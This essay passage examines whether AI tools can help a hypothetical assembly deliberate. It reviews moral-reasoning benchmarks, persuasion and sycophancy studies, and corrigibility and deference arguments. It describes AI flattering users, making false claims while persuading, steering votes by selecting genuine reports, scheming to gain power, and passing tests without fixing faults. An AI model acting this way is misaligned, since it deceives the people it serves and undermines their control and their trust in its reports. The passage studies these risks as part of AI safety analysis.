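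The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied 85% of the criteria on harmlessness and 52% of those on logical reasoning, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 80% and 27%. When *MoReBench* also asked models to reason within particular moral theories, they scored an average of 66% on Kant's ethics of duty and 65% on utilitarianism, but 58% on Aristotle's ethics of virtue. A tool with the same pattern might give the assembly a better utilitarian case than an Aristotelian one, even if it had no aim of its own.

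Zhu and Lazar (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026) think this test makes models look worse than they are. When they asked three leading models to write criteria, as the experts had, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' lists contained. Zhu and Lazar also judged many of the experts' criteria too specific. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, a process that changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

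The comparison of lists is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but the higher scores are harder to interpret. Zhu and Lazar graded 13 models by the revised standard, including the two that had revised it. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. The revised test may therefore reward mentioning the right considerations more than reasoning well about them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of test does not show whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it. They also cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

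Cooper and colleagues tested a narrower skill, telling good objections from bad ones, which the assembly could use directly. Experts rated 951 objections to arguments about ethics, the mind, politics and other subjects. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

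A good objection to this is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. A bad objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated the bad objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

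GPT-5, the best model in the test, came closer to the experts. Its ratings differed from the main rater's by a weighted average of 0.21, while a second expert's differed by 0.14. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may have closed the gap. Letting models reason for longer before answering made little difference, and Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and coding.

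The experts could often agree on how strong an objection was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. So members who disagreed about the total view could still test whether the tool judged arguments about it fairly. But the test would be only as reliable as the raters' judgment, and in this case one person rated nearly all the objections.

High scores on such tests are mainly evidence of what a tool can do, and the members would also need to know what it is disposed to do. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges with different views of what law is can reach different judgments from the same statutes. Its benchmark tests separately whether models understand legal philosophy and whether they can apply it. A tool might do both very well and still interpret the settlers' constitution for the members using a philosophy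 of law they would reject.

### The case for optimism

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought. They give 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that is impossible, they think AIs would probably get closer to them than humans do.

Philosophy needs few experiments, so it could advance quickly once there were many capable AIs. Humans also know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. Humans evolved intelligence for reasons other than philosophy, and some philosophical ability came with it. The same might happen with AI, especially if developers aim for it. A world full of very capable AIs could also invent better methods than anyone has thought of.

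The example about the universe shows that people can know something without a test. But almost everyone agrees about that example, whereas the licence depends on questions that still divide careful people after centuries of argument. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, it should be easier for AI to find, because what people would value is a verifiable fact. But nobody can run the thousand years of ideal reflection to check the AI's prediction of its outcome.

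Another worry is that an AI with no feelings might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that such an AI would probably absorb human attitudes from its training data. If that were not enough, people could build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But they would have to know which AIs are conscious, which is one of the questions the assembly wanted help with.

One of their practical proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agreed with the conclusions, and the best AIs would then grade the next generation. The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many readers can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good, though they could not have written his books. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the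 ladder might lead to several moral views, since a perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well.

The plan they find most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that follow different rules of reasoning, some giving more weight to intuitions about particular cases and others to simple theories. People would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

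Suppose the AI that prefers simple theories gets 92% of its forecasts right, and the one that relies on intuitions gets 85%. The members put their moral questions to the first, and it endorses the total view, partly because that view's formula is simpler than the critical-level one. Its forecasts are evidence that simple theories predict events well, but not that the truth about morality is simple. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason may differ between forecasting and moral questions, and that good reasoning might not reach the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. Models' scores on *MoReBench* had almost no relation to their scores in mathematics and coding, which is a small reason for caution.

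Bentham's Bulldog would also use several methods and trust the answers they converged on. That agreement would be weaker evidence if all the AIs had learned ethics from the same human writing.

### When the judges are the problem

All these methods rely on people to write the examples, grade the arguments or decide which results to believe. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people are not good enough for the job. Every leading moral theory has serious problems. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realize how bad. They care a lot about power and status, and in most places careful moral thought brings them little of either. They fall for plausible-sounding systems of ideas, such as Ayn Rand's Objectivism. They also do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it.

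If this is right, an AI that sincerely helps people think could still leave them with the wrong answers. Suppose the tool gives the members the ten best arguments on each side, but they tend to prefer arguments that make their own generation look wise. They might choose badly even though the tool was completely fair. If its developers then trained the next version on the members' ratings, that version would supply more of the arguments the members already liked too much. Dai counts both tool AI and Scientist AI among the partial solutions that people are too quick to believe in.

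According to the comment under Carlsmith's essay, AIs might overtake humans in most fields while their philosophy remained poor or distorted, and by then it could be too late to stop. The comment also expresses doubt that human grading would stay reliable against an AI with superhuman skill at earning good grades.

Ord is sympathetic to Dai's concerns, but he says he is not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. It is hard to say what humans are bad compared with, because we know of no species that does philosophy better. The charge of overconfidence is easier to support. Philosophers confidently hold views that contradict one another, so many of them must be wrong, except on questions that have no correct answer. Carlsmith suspects that some questions are like this.

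Another commenter disputes one of Dai's examples, the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose leaders said they wanted to do as much good as possible. Dai cites the collapse as a case of people overrating their own competence. The commenter attributes it to fraud and bad incentives, and adds that some people are much better judges than others. The assembly could try to appoint the better ones, though its members would have to recognize them.

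Dai's argument would apply equally if the assembly replaced its tool with human philosophers, because the same members would have to judge the philosophers' advice. Dai's main hope is that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time and may continue to if nothing permanently stops them. Future members might therefore be better judges than the present ones, but they could decide the question only if the present members refused.

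## When does advice become control in practice?

The assembly's tool has no vote, but it could still end up deciding whether the ships leave. It could change what the members believe or value until they vote as it would have voted. Or the members could keep their beliefs and values but stop using them, and approve whatever the tool proposes.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead them to believe that the forest is only degraded scrub. It might subtly pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or, short of time, they might let the AI write their public comment and send one that misstates their position. In each case they keep the right to comment, but the comment is no longer really theirs.

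### Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Good advice changes people's minds, so the assembly cannot simply forbid its tool to do so. If a member stops supporting the licence because the tool shows them that the settlers broke their own laws, the tool has done its job. The worry is that it could also change the member's mind by raising the subject whenever they were tired and frightened.

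Carlsmith thinks people care a lot about the difference between manipulation and legitimate influence but do not understand it well. Brainwashing is plainly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. For example, a recording of settlers mourning their dead might help members grasp that the settlers have feelings, or it might stop members from thinking about the risks.

People can manage with a vague line between advice and control because they are not very good at controlling one another. Carlsmith expects highly capable AIs to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. An AI that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulation would therefore keep facing cases that people have never had to settle.

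The AI could not always ask people what they would count as manipulation. The case might be too complicated for them to understand, or there might be no time. The way the AI explains the case may also determine their answer. Suppose it can predict that 80% of members will approve of a method given one true description, but only 30% will approve given another. Its choice of description would then decide whether most members approve. It could give members both descriptions, but it would still have to choose which to put first and how much to say about each.

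Carlsmith thinks it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been, if AIs systematically manipulated humans, even if people were still alive and voting. A tool used by the assembly therefore needs good judgement about how to influence people, even if all its statements are true.

### How far a conversation can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI can change people's political views through conversation. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues.

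The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

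A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They paid the debaters to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI moved them by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still moved opinions by about four points less than the AI did.

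The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the speaker had lied.

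Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. If an assembly of 1,000 members started with 400 in favour of the licence and 600 against, and 48% of the opponents switched, the licence would have 688 supporters. That estimate is probably too high, because survey participants may hold their views on UK policy loosely, and members who had studied the licence for years should be harder to persuade. But the members would also spend far longer with their tool than the fourteen minutes these conversations typically lasted.

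A tool can also shift opinions without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. Members who used the tool only to polish their speeches might be exposed to the same effect. Their colleagues might also be misled, since AI help can change how readers perceive a writer's opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates this problem.

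### Flattery and moral advice

In the persuasion experiments, the models argued for one side. A tool that takes no side can still distort a decision by telling people what they want to hear.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

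Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Part of this gap may come from the non-flattering AI making people doubt themselves. But either way, the AI's manner affected how people judged their own conduct.

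One explanation is that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint of the same title. A tool that treated the assembly this way would assure both supporters and opponents that they were right. They would then have less reason to listen to one another, even though the tool had pushed nobody towards a particular vote.

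In another of the experiments, flattery had much the same effect whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a human, so a label on the tool's reports identifying their source would probably do little to protect people.

People also readily accept moral verdicts from AI. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on how to resolve a moral dilemma swayed people's judgement even when it came with no argument. The paper suggests that people will take any advice that relieves them of the burden of a dilemma. Reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), where an AI's recommendation influenced people about as much as human social pressure when it came with reasons, and less when it did not. Neither result suggests that members would follow the tool less if it had to give reasons.

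However, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* also supports earlier findings that people become more averse to algorithms when the stakes are high and the question is moral. The assembly's members might therefore be more guarded than people judging an invented dilemma.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for these patterns outside the laboratory. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for harm, such as when the AI confirmed a delusion or a user handed over moral judgements entirely.

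Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind depended heavily on the subject. It was below 1% for conversations about software, about 5% for society and culture, and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. The assembly's question has more in common with the last two subjects than with software.

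When the AI acted as a moral judge, users had nearly always asked it to, with questions like "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back. They also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Members' satisfaction with their tool would therefore be a poor warning sign that its advice was becoming control. A developer who trained the tool on their ratings might make the problem worse, though in a separate test, a standard Anthropic model for predicting human preferences neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

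Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a user had adopted a moral judgement that was not really their own. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone whose values had changed without their noticing.

### Where AI has helped groups deliberate

The best evidence that AI can improve deliberation comes from the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested on small groups in the UK. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each person writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows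 people the winning statement. They criticize it, the system revises it, and they vote on the result.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the research, published in 2024, involved 5,734 people. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The system's revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight, rather than simply siding with majorities.

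These results show that people liked the statements, not that the statements were right. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes the critic Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize consensus may work against real deliberation. The assembly might unanimously endorse "settlement should begin once it is safe" while its members disagree completely about what "safe" means. Some people may not accept such a mediator at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that certain groups are much less willing to take part when AI is involved.

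Still, like the Habermas Machine, the assembly could have people write their own opinions before the AI contributes anything and vote on its work afterwards.

### What short experiments cannot show

Most of these experiments studied a single sitting. The assembly might use its tool every day for ten years, and nobody has tested anything like that.

In follow-up surveys for the 2025 persuasion experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The two projects used different models, but together their results suggest that most of a shift fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

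The total shift over ten years depends heavily on whether that small part ever fades. Suppose the tool moves a member by 2 points each month, and 14% of each shift is permanent. After 120 months, the permanent part alone would add up to about 34 points. If instead at most 40% of each shift survived its first month and all of it was gone within a year, the total would never exceed about 11 points. Members might also learn to discount the tool, as people do with advertising, and then each conversation would move them less. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

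Real-world records do not resolve the question either. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person over time. In a different set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, worrying patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the increase might have come from changes in the models, in the users, or in who chose to leave ratings.

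The assembly would also find it hard to measure the tool's influence on its members. The experiments compared people who had talked to a persuasive or flattering AI with similar people who had not. If every member had learned about the settlers from the tool, the assembly would have nobody to compare them with.

### The child king and his vizier

The members can lose control of the decision even if the tool never changes their minds. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a child king who trusts his grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes, you would need to know what the vizier thinks and could mostly ignore what the king thinks. The vizier doesn't need to deceive the king, because the king probably has no views of his own on matters like taxation.

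Staff could test who is really deciding by varying the tool's recommendation. A high approval rate can't settle this, because a tool that has had 196 of its last 200 proposals accepted may simply be good at proposing what the members want. On a minor question, and with the members' consent to such trials, staff could give all 1,000 of them the same evidence but tell a random half that the tool recommends "yes" and the other half that it recommends "no". If 65% of the first half and 55% of the second vote "yes", the members are mostly judging for themselves. If the figures are 95% and 10%, the tool's recommendation is largely determining how they vote.

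Members could pass this test and still have lost much of their control. A president might make every decision personally but base them all on briefings from an AI. A commenter on the draft suggests calling this "epistemic handoff" and says it "starts to feel a lot like decision handoff in disguise".

Suppose the trial settlement has produced 200 incident reports, half of which reflect well on the settlers and half badly. Members have time to read 20, and have agreed to refuse the licence if more than a third of those are bad. The tool picks 16 good reports and 4 bad ones, all of them genuine. Only a fifth are bad, so the members vote "yes". If the tool had picked ten of each, they would have voted "no". A tool that can predict how members will respond to evidence can therefore control their vote through its selection of reports.

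Relying on someone else's briefing does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor controls both the treatments available to a patient and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. When a briefing is accurate and balanced, people can still decide according to their own values. In the example, the assembly could remove most of the danger by drawing the 20 reports at random, since the tool would then not choose them. That works for incident reports, but no one can randomly sample the considerations that bear on whether digital minds matter.

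Another commenter on the draft says that for a full decision handoff to go well, AIs would have to be wise and competent even on open-ended questions whose answers are very hard to check, genuinely try to do what people want on those questions, and not seek power for themselves. The commenter suspects that the first two conditions may be harder to meet than the third. If the members approve every proposal a tool makes, that tool would have to meet all three. Until the ships leave, the members could still dismiss the tool, which they could not do with a successor, but that protects them little if they have stopped looking for reasons to dismiss it.

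### A reflection that nobody reads

Both ways of losing control could happen at once in a simulated reflection. Suppose the tool simulates every member, lets the simulated assembly debate for ten thousand years, and returns only the word "grant". The real members then adopt that verdict.

They are now in the child king's position, and they can hardly read the whole record. Even if the simulated assembly produced only 100 pages a year, a member reading 200 pages a day would need about fourteen years to read all ten thousand years of debate. That debate has also changed what the simulated members believe and value, and nobody outside was watching. The tool determined which arguments they heard first, who talked to whom and when the debate ended.

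The members have a serious reason to adopt the verdict anyway. If the simulations are accurate and the debate took place under conditions the members would have chosen, "grant" is what they would have concluded with more time. It might reflect their values better than their current opinion. But they have only the tool's report that both of these things are true. They also can't tell whether their simulated selves became wiser or were gradually talked into the verdict.

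Members could learn a little more by asking for many runs with different starting conditions. If 97 of 100 simulated assemblies voted to grant the licence, the result would not depend much on the order of the arguments, although all 100 might share a flaw in how the tool simulates people. If the split was 55 to 45, the tool could have delivered either verdict by choosing which run to report. Members who receive only one verdict cannot tell which of these cases they are in.

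Delegated deliberation already exists on a small scale. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent people. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join debates on its own, and the user need not be aware of most of them. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

Low and colleagues compared the opinions that agents wrote unattended with those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Unattended opinions in the same debate were more alike, with an average text similarity of 0.745 out of a maximum of 1, against 0.649 for those based on interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about a user did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues think the unattended opinions may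 reflect the model's view of the topic rather than the user's. The comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who sound alike may really agree. But if one model plays all 1,000 members of a simulated assembly, they could be unanimous because they all express the model's view.

The website lets users rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has said, and a weekly email shows them a recent action that may have misrepresented them. The Habermas Machine predicts people's votes, but they still cast the actual votes themselves. An assembly that adopts a simulated verdict without reading it gives up this chance to object, and it would be too late to object after the launch.

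### How the members could keep the decision

One precaution, based on the 2026 persuasion experiments, is to limit how much the tool writes and how quickly. At human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was as persuasive as the coached debaters rather than more so. People also felt that they had learned less from it, so a limit would give the members less information as well as put less pressure on them.

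A rival tool could check the first one's claims and point out reports it left out. Members would need that help because people rarely notice false claims on their own. But if both tools overwhelm members with arguments, the more persuasive one may win the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could flow to whoever can afford the most capable systems, or to the companies that build them. A rival tool also wouldn't correct a bias that both share.

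The assembly could ask a third of its members, chosen at random, to deliberate without AI. If 70% of the tool's users favoured the licence and only 40% of the others did, the tool had almost certainly changed people's minds. That would be a reason to investigate, but not to side with the 40%, because the tool might have changed minds by informing people. Staff would also have to keep the two groups apart, because users would repeat the tool's arguments to the others.

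It would also help if members stopped using the tool a year before the vote. Most of the effect of any one conversation should have faded by then, and the assembly can usually wait a year. But members would also forget some of what was true and useful, and a delay does less to weaken beliefs that people have already relied on. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most of the users who had adopted false beliefs that the AI confirmed, and had often acted on them, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

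The most demanding safeguard would let members vote for the licence only if they could explain their reasons and answer hostile questions without the tool. Members who had approved a proposal out of habit, or adopted a simulated verdict without reading it, would fail this test. But a member whom the tool had persuaded might pass easily by repeating its arguments. The rule would also exclude any true conclusion that was too difficult for a human to explain. That would be too strict for technical facts, since members can reasonably rely on a computer-checked proof that none of them can follow. The rule is more reasonable for the judgement that this civilization should inherit the future. If no member can explain why the licence is right, they cannot tell a wise verdict from a merely persuasive one, and they can still refuse and ask again later.

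## Can trust grow step by step from a tool to a successor?

If the members refuse the licence for now, they could build trust in AI gradually. They would start with a tool whose work they can check, use it to help build a slightly better one, and rely on each new version a little more. They would not have to justify successor trust all at once. But each generation would be harder to check than the last, so the plan works only if the AIs remove old errors about as fast as they introduce new ones.

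### The basin of corrigibility

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the best-known reason to expect that trust can grow step by step. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people find and fix the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed and in control, and makes sure later AIs do the same.

An ordinary agent that builds another agent will usually want the new one to share its own preferences. If people gave the first agent a slightly distorted version of what they want, the distortion will persist and may grow with each round of copying. A corrigible agent instead wants the new agent to share the people's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that people would like it to understand them better.

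Some of the settlement's citizens merge into a single mind, and the members' tool might have picked up an idea of death that differs from the members'. If the tool were an ordinary agent, it would train the next tool to share its idea. If it were corrigible, it would tell the members it was unsure how they see mergers and build the next tool to follow their answer.

Christiano therefore thinks people need only get close enough to the target. He compares developing AI to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. The technical term for this is a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points that all lead to the same place.

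He warns that an AI is not in the basin if it accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values, since a slight difference in values would turn it into an opponent. Some small changes to an AI could also move it out of the basin. He calls the argument "not at all formal".

Yudkowsky objects that a principle that seems harmless in an AI less intelligent than humans might lead to extreme behaviour when a far more intelligent one reconsiders it. Christiano replies that he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than be a principle the AI reinterprets. That is a prediction about how future AIs will work, and researchers have done little to test such ideas. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, essentially no experiments had followed up his proposal.

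### The basin of good deference

An AI might sincerely want people to stay in control but plan so badly that they lose control. Ryan Greenblatt sets a more demanding standard in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He uses *deferring* to AIs to mean letting them do almost all the work of building later AIs, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He says AIs are in the *Basin of Good Deference* if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they build have more of these qualities, without causing a catastrophe in the process.

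To be in the basin, the AIs must not be *scheming*, which means pretending to be trustworthy in order to gain power later. They must accept correction from some agreed group of people, be honest with that group and not manipulate it. They must also try hard on confusing questions whose answers nobody can check. Greenblatt's rough target is the judgement of the best human experts in AI safety and the character of a group of fairly virtuous researchers. The AIs would have to keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work, during which thousands of copies would talk mostly to one another and might form echo chambers.

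They would not need to be perfect. Greenblatt names four prominent people in AI safety who disagree with one another a lot, and thinks judgement as good as any of theirs would probably be good enough. Poorer choices might make the work several times slower without making it much more dangerous.

He guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over rival developers, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The estimate doesn't include the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 50%, and a bad start always ended in failure, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

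Greenblatt is "pretty confident" that something like the basin is real, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to get into. He finds it more plausible that the basin is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. If it doesn't exist, people could still defer to AIs on other work, but not on making the next AIs trustworthy, which is what the step-by-step plan needs most.

### Between a tool and a successor

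Under what Greenblatt calls full deference, AIs would deal with the dangers of the transition and keep options open, but humans would still decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the rest of the universe. In the terms of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, people would hand off trust and most decisions, but keep these. Similarly, the assembly could defer to AIs on everything from engineering to defence and still keep the vote on the licence itself.

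The AIs would still have a large influence on that vote. They would have to work out what counts as manipulation when the speaker is far more persuasive than any human, and Greenblatt accepts that the answer may depend on values people have not yet settled. He also says that poor advice about the long-run use of resources could be catastrophic even if no AI seizes power.

The last step, from helper to successor, is also a problem. Each generation in the basin gets better at helping people who can correct it, but a successor has to do well without anyone able to correct it. A hundred generations might produce a superb helper and still give little evidence of how it would rule. Greenblatt thinks building a sovereign AI would by default be substantially worse than building one that leaves the options with people.

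The last step would tolerate errors as well as the earlier ones do only if there were a similar basin of attraction around good values, so that an AI with roughly the right values would improve them by its own efforts. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), a response to Christiano, examines whether such a basin exists. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, the basin would have to reliably draw AIs all the way to its centre, because getting close would not be enough.

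### How errors build up or level off

A simple calculation shows how much depends on correction. If each generation of AI passes on 99% of what matters to the next, and nobody repairs the loss, about 90% is left after ten generations. After a hundred, the share left is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%.

Now let each generation also repair some of what earlier ones got wrong. On a scale where 0 means no error, each generation adds 0.01 and corrects a tenth of the error it inherited:

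new error = old error − (0.1 × old error) + 0.01

| Generation | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The corrections are tiny at first because there is little error to correct. Once the error reaches 0.1, correcting a tenth of it removes 0.01, which cancels the new mistake, so the error levels off. If each generation corrected only a twentieth of the error, it would level off at 0.2.

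A basin also has an edge, because an AI that has gone wrong enough may no longer be willing or able to correct itself. If the edge is at 0.2, a generation that inherits an error of 0.1 and adds 0.15 instead of the usual 0.01 ends up past it, at 0.24, and its descendants keep drifting. A single large change, such as a new training method, can therefore be more dangerous than many small ones that add up to the same amount.

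### Correcting an error that nobody can measure

Nobody can measure how far an AI's moral views are from the right ones, but correction can still work without a measurement if more than half of the changes are improvements. Suppose each correction removes a tenth of the error when it goes the right way and adds a tenth when it goes the wrong way. If 90% of corrections go the right way, the average error levels off at 0.125. If only 60% do, it levels off at 0.5. At 50%, the corrections cancel out on average, and the error grows as it would without them.

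People and AIs can do better than a coin toss only if they compare each generation with something that has not drifted along with it. Staff could lock away an unaltered copy of the first tool and the present members' answers to 500 hard moral cases, then put the same cases to every new generation. They would notice if the answers changed, even if they did not know which answer was right, and the members could argue about whether the change was progress. This would not expose a mistake that the members and the first tool already shared.

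The errors must also not damage the ability to notice errors. For example, an AI that has become slightly less honest will probably be slightly less willing to report the change.

Undetectable errors must also not accumulate. Suppose each generation adds 0.008 of detectable error and 0.002 of undetectable error. After a hundred generations, the detectable error has levelled off at 0.08, but the undetectable error has reached 0.2 and is still growing. Every test would show that the error had been steady for decades of development, although the true total had reached 0.28.

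In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that hidden errors of this kind will make the plan fail. He compares the plan to building a new type of cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake but that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix the leaks they find on the lake, but the remaining faults will show up only in the ocean. Shipbuilders can still succeed because they can estimate how hard waves will hit, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately.

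Gillen thinks AI researchers lack any comparable theory. When an AI misbehaves, the easiest remedy is to train it on examples of the misbehaviour, which may remove the cause or only teach it to pass the test. An AI that wants to help would be little better off, because it too would have to guess how it would behave after years of learning and self-improvement. To do better, it would have to invent a way to build AI that people can understand well enough to engineer.

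Gillen concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed" to fail. The ship example is good evidence that tests alone are not enough, but his near-certainty comes from trying to imagine flaws that would pass every test, and he admits that this method could be biased in either direction. He agrees with the optimists that every fault people catch improves the odds a little, but disagrees about how soon those improvements will stop.

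### Training a better judge than yourself

The plan also has a problem at the start. Yudkowsky asked the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a charitable foundation that runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong. The judges keep choosing essays that say AI is even less dangerous than the foundation thought. An AI trained on their decisions would learn to reassure them.

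Clymer argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) that people should reward how an AI forms its beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. Graders would look at how it responds to new evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. To keep their own opinions from affecting the grades, they would use questions such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment and avoid ones such as whether guns should be legal. Several AIs with slightly different training would then research an important question together, debate it and give a joint answer.

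Developers could test the method by withholding everything written after 2020 and seeing whether the AIs forecast events better than people do and rediscover the main results in various fields. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who smooth the ice in front of a moving stone but do not place it on the target.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Clymer described how such an AI might grow into a much better one. An AI that can do what a top researcher does in three months would create one that can do six months' work, which would create one that can do a year's. Eight doublings would turn three months of work into 64 years. Each AI would have to judge only a small change, and people would have to get only the first ones right. Yudkowsky asked whether this amounted to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up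 to 140. Clymer accepted the description, except that he would say "creating" instead of "controlling".

Clymer and Yudkowsky both think much depends on the first AIs. Clymer says his method fails if those AIs only pretend to seek the truth, and he thinks human researchers' main task is to prevent this. Yudkowsky doubts that the researchers can, because he thinks an AI able to imitate him well would already be dangerous.

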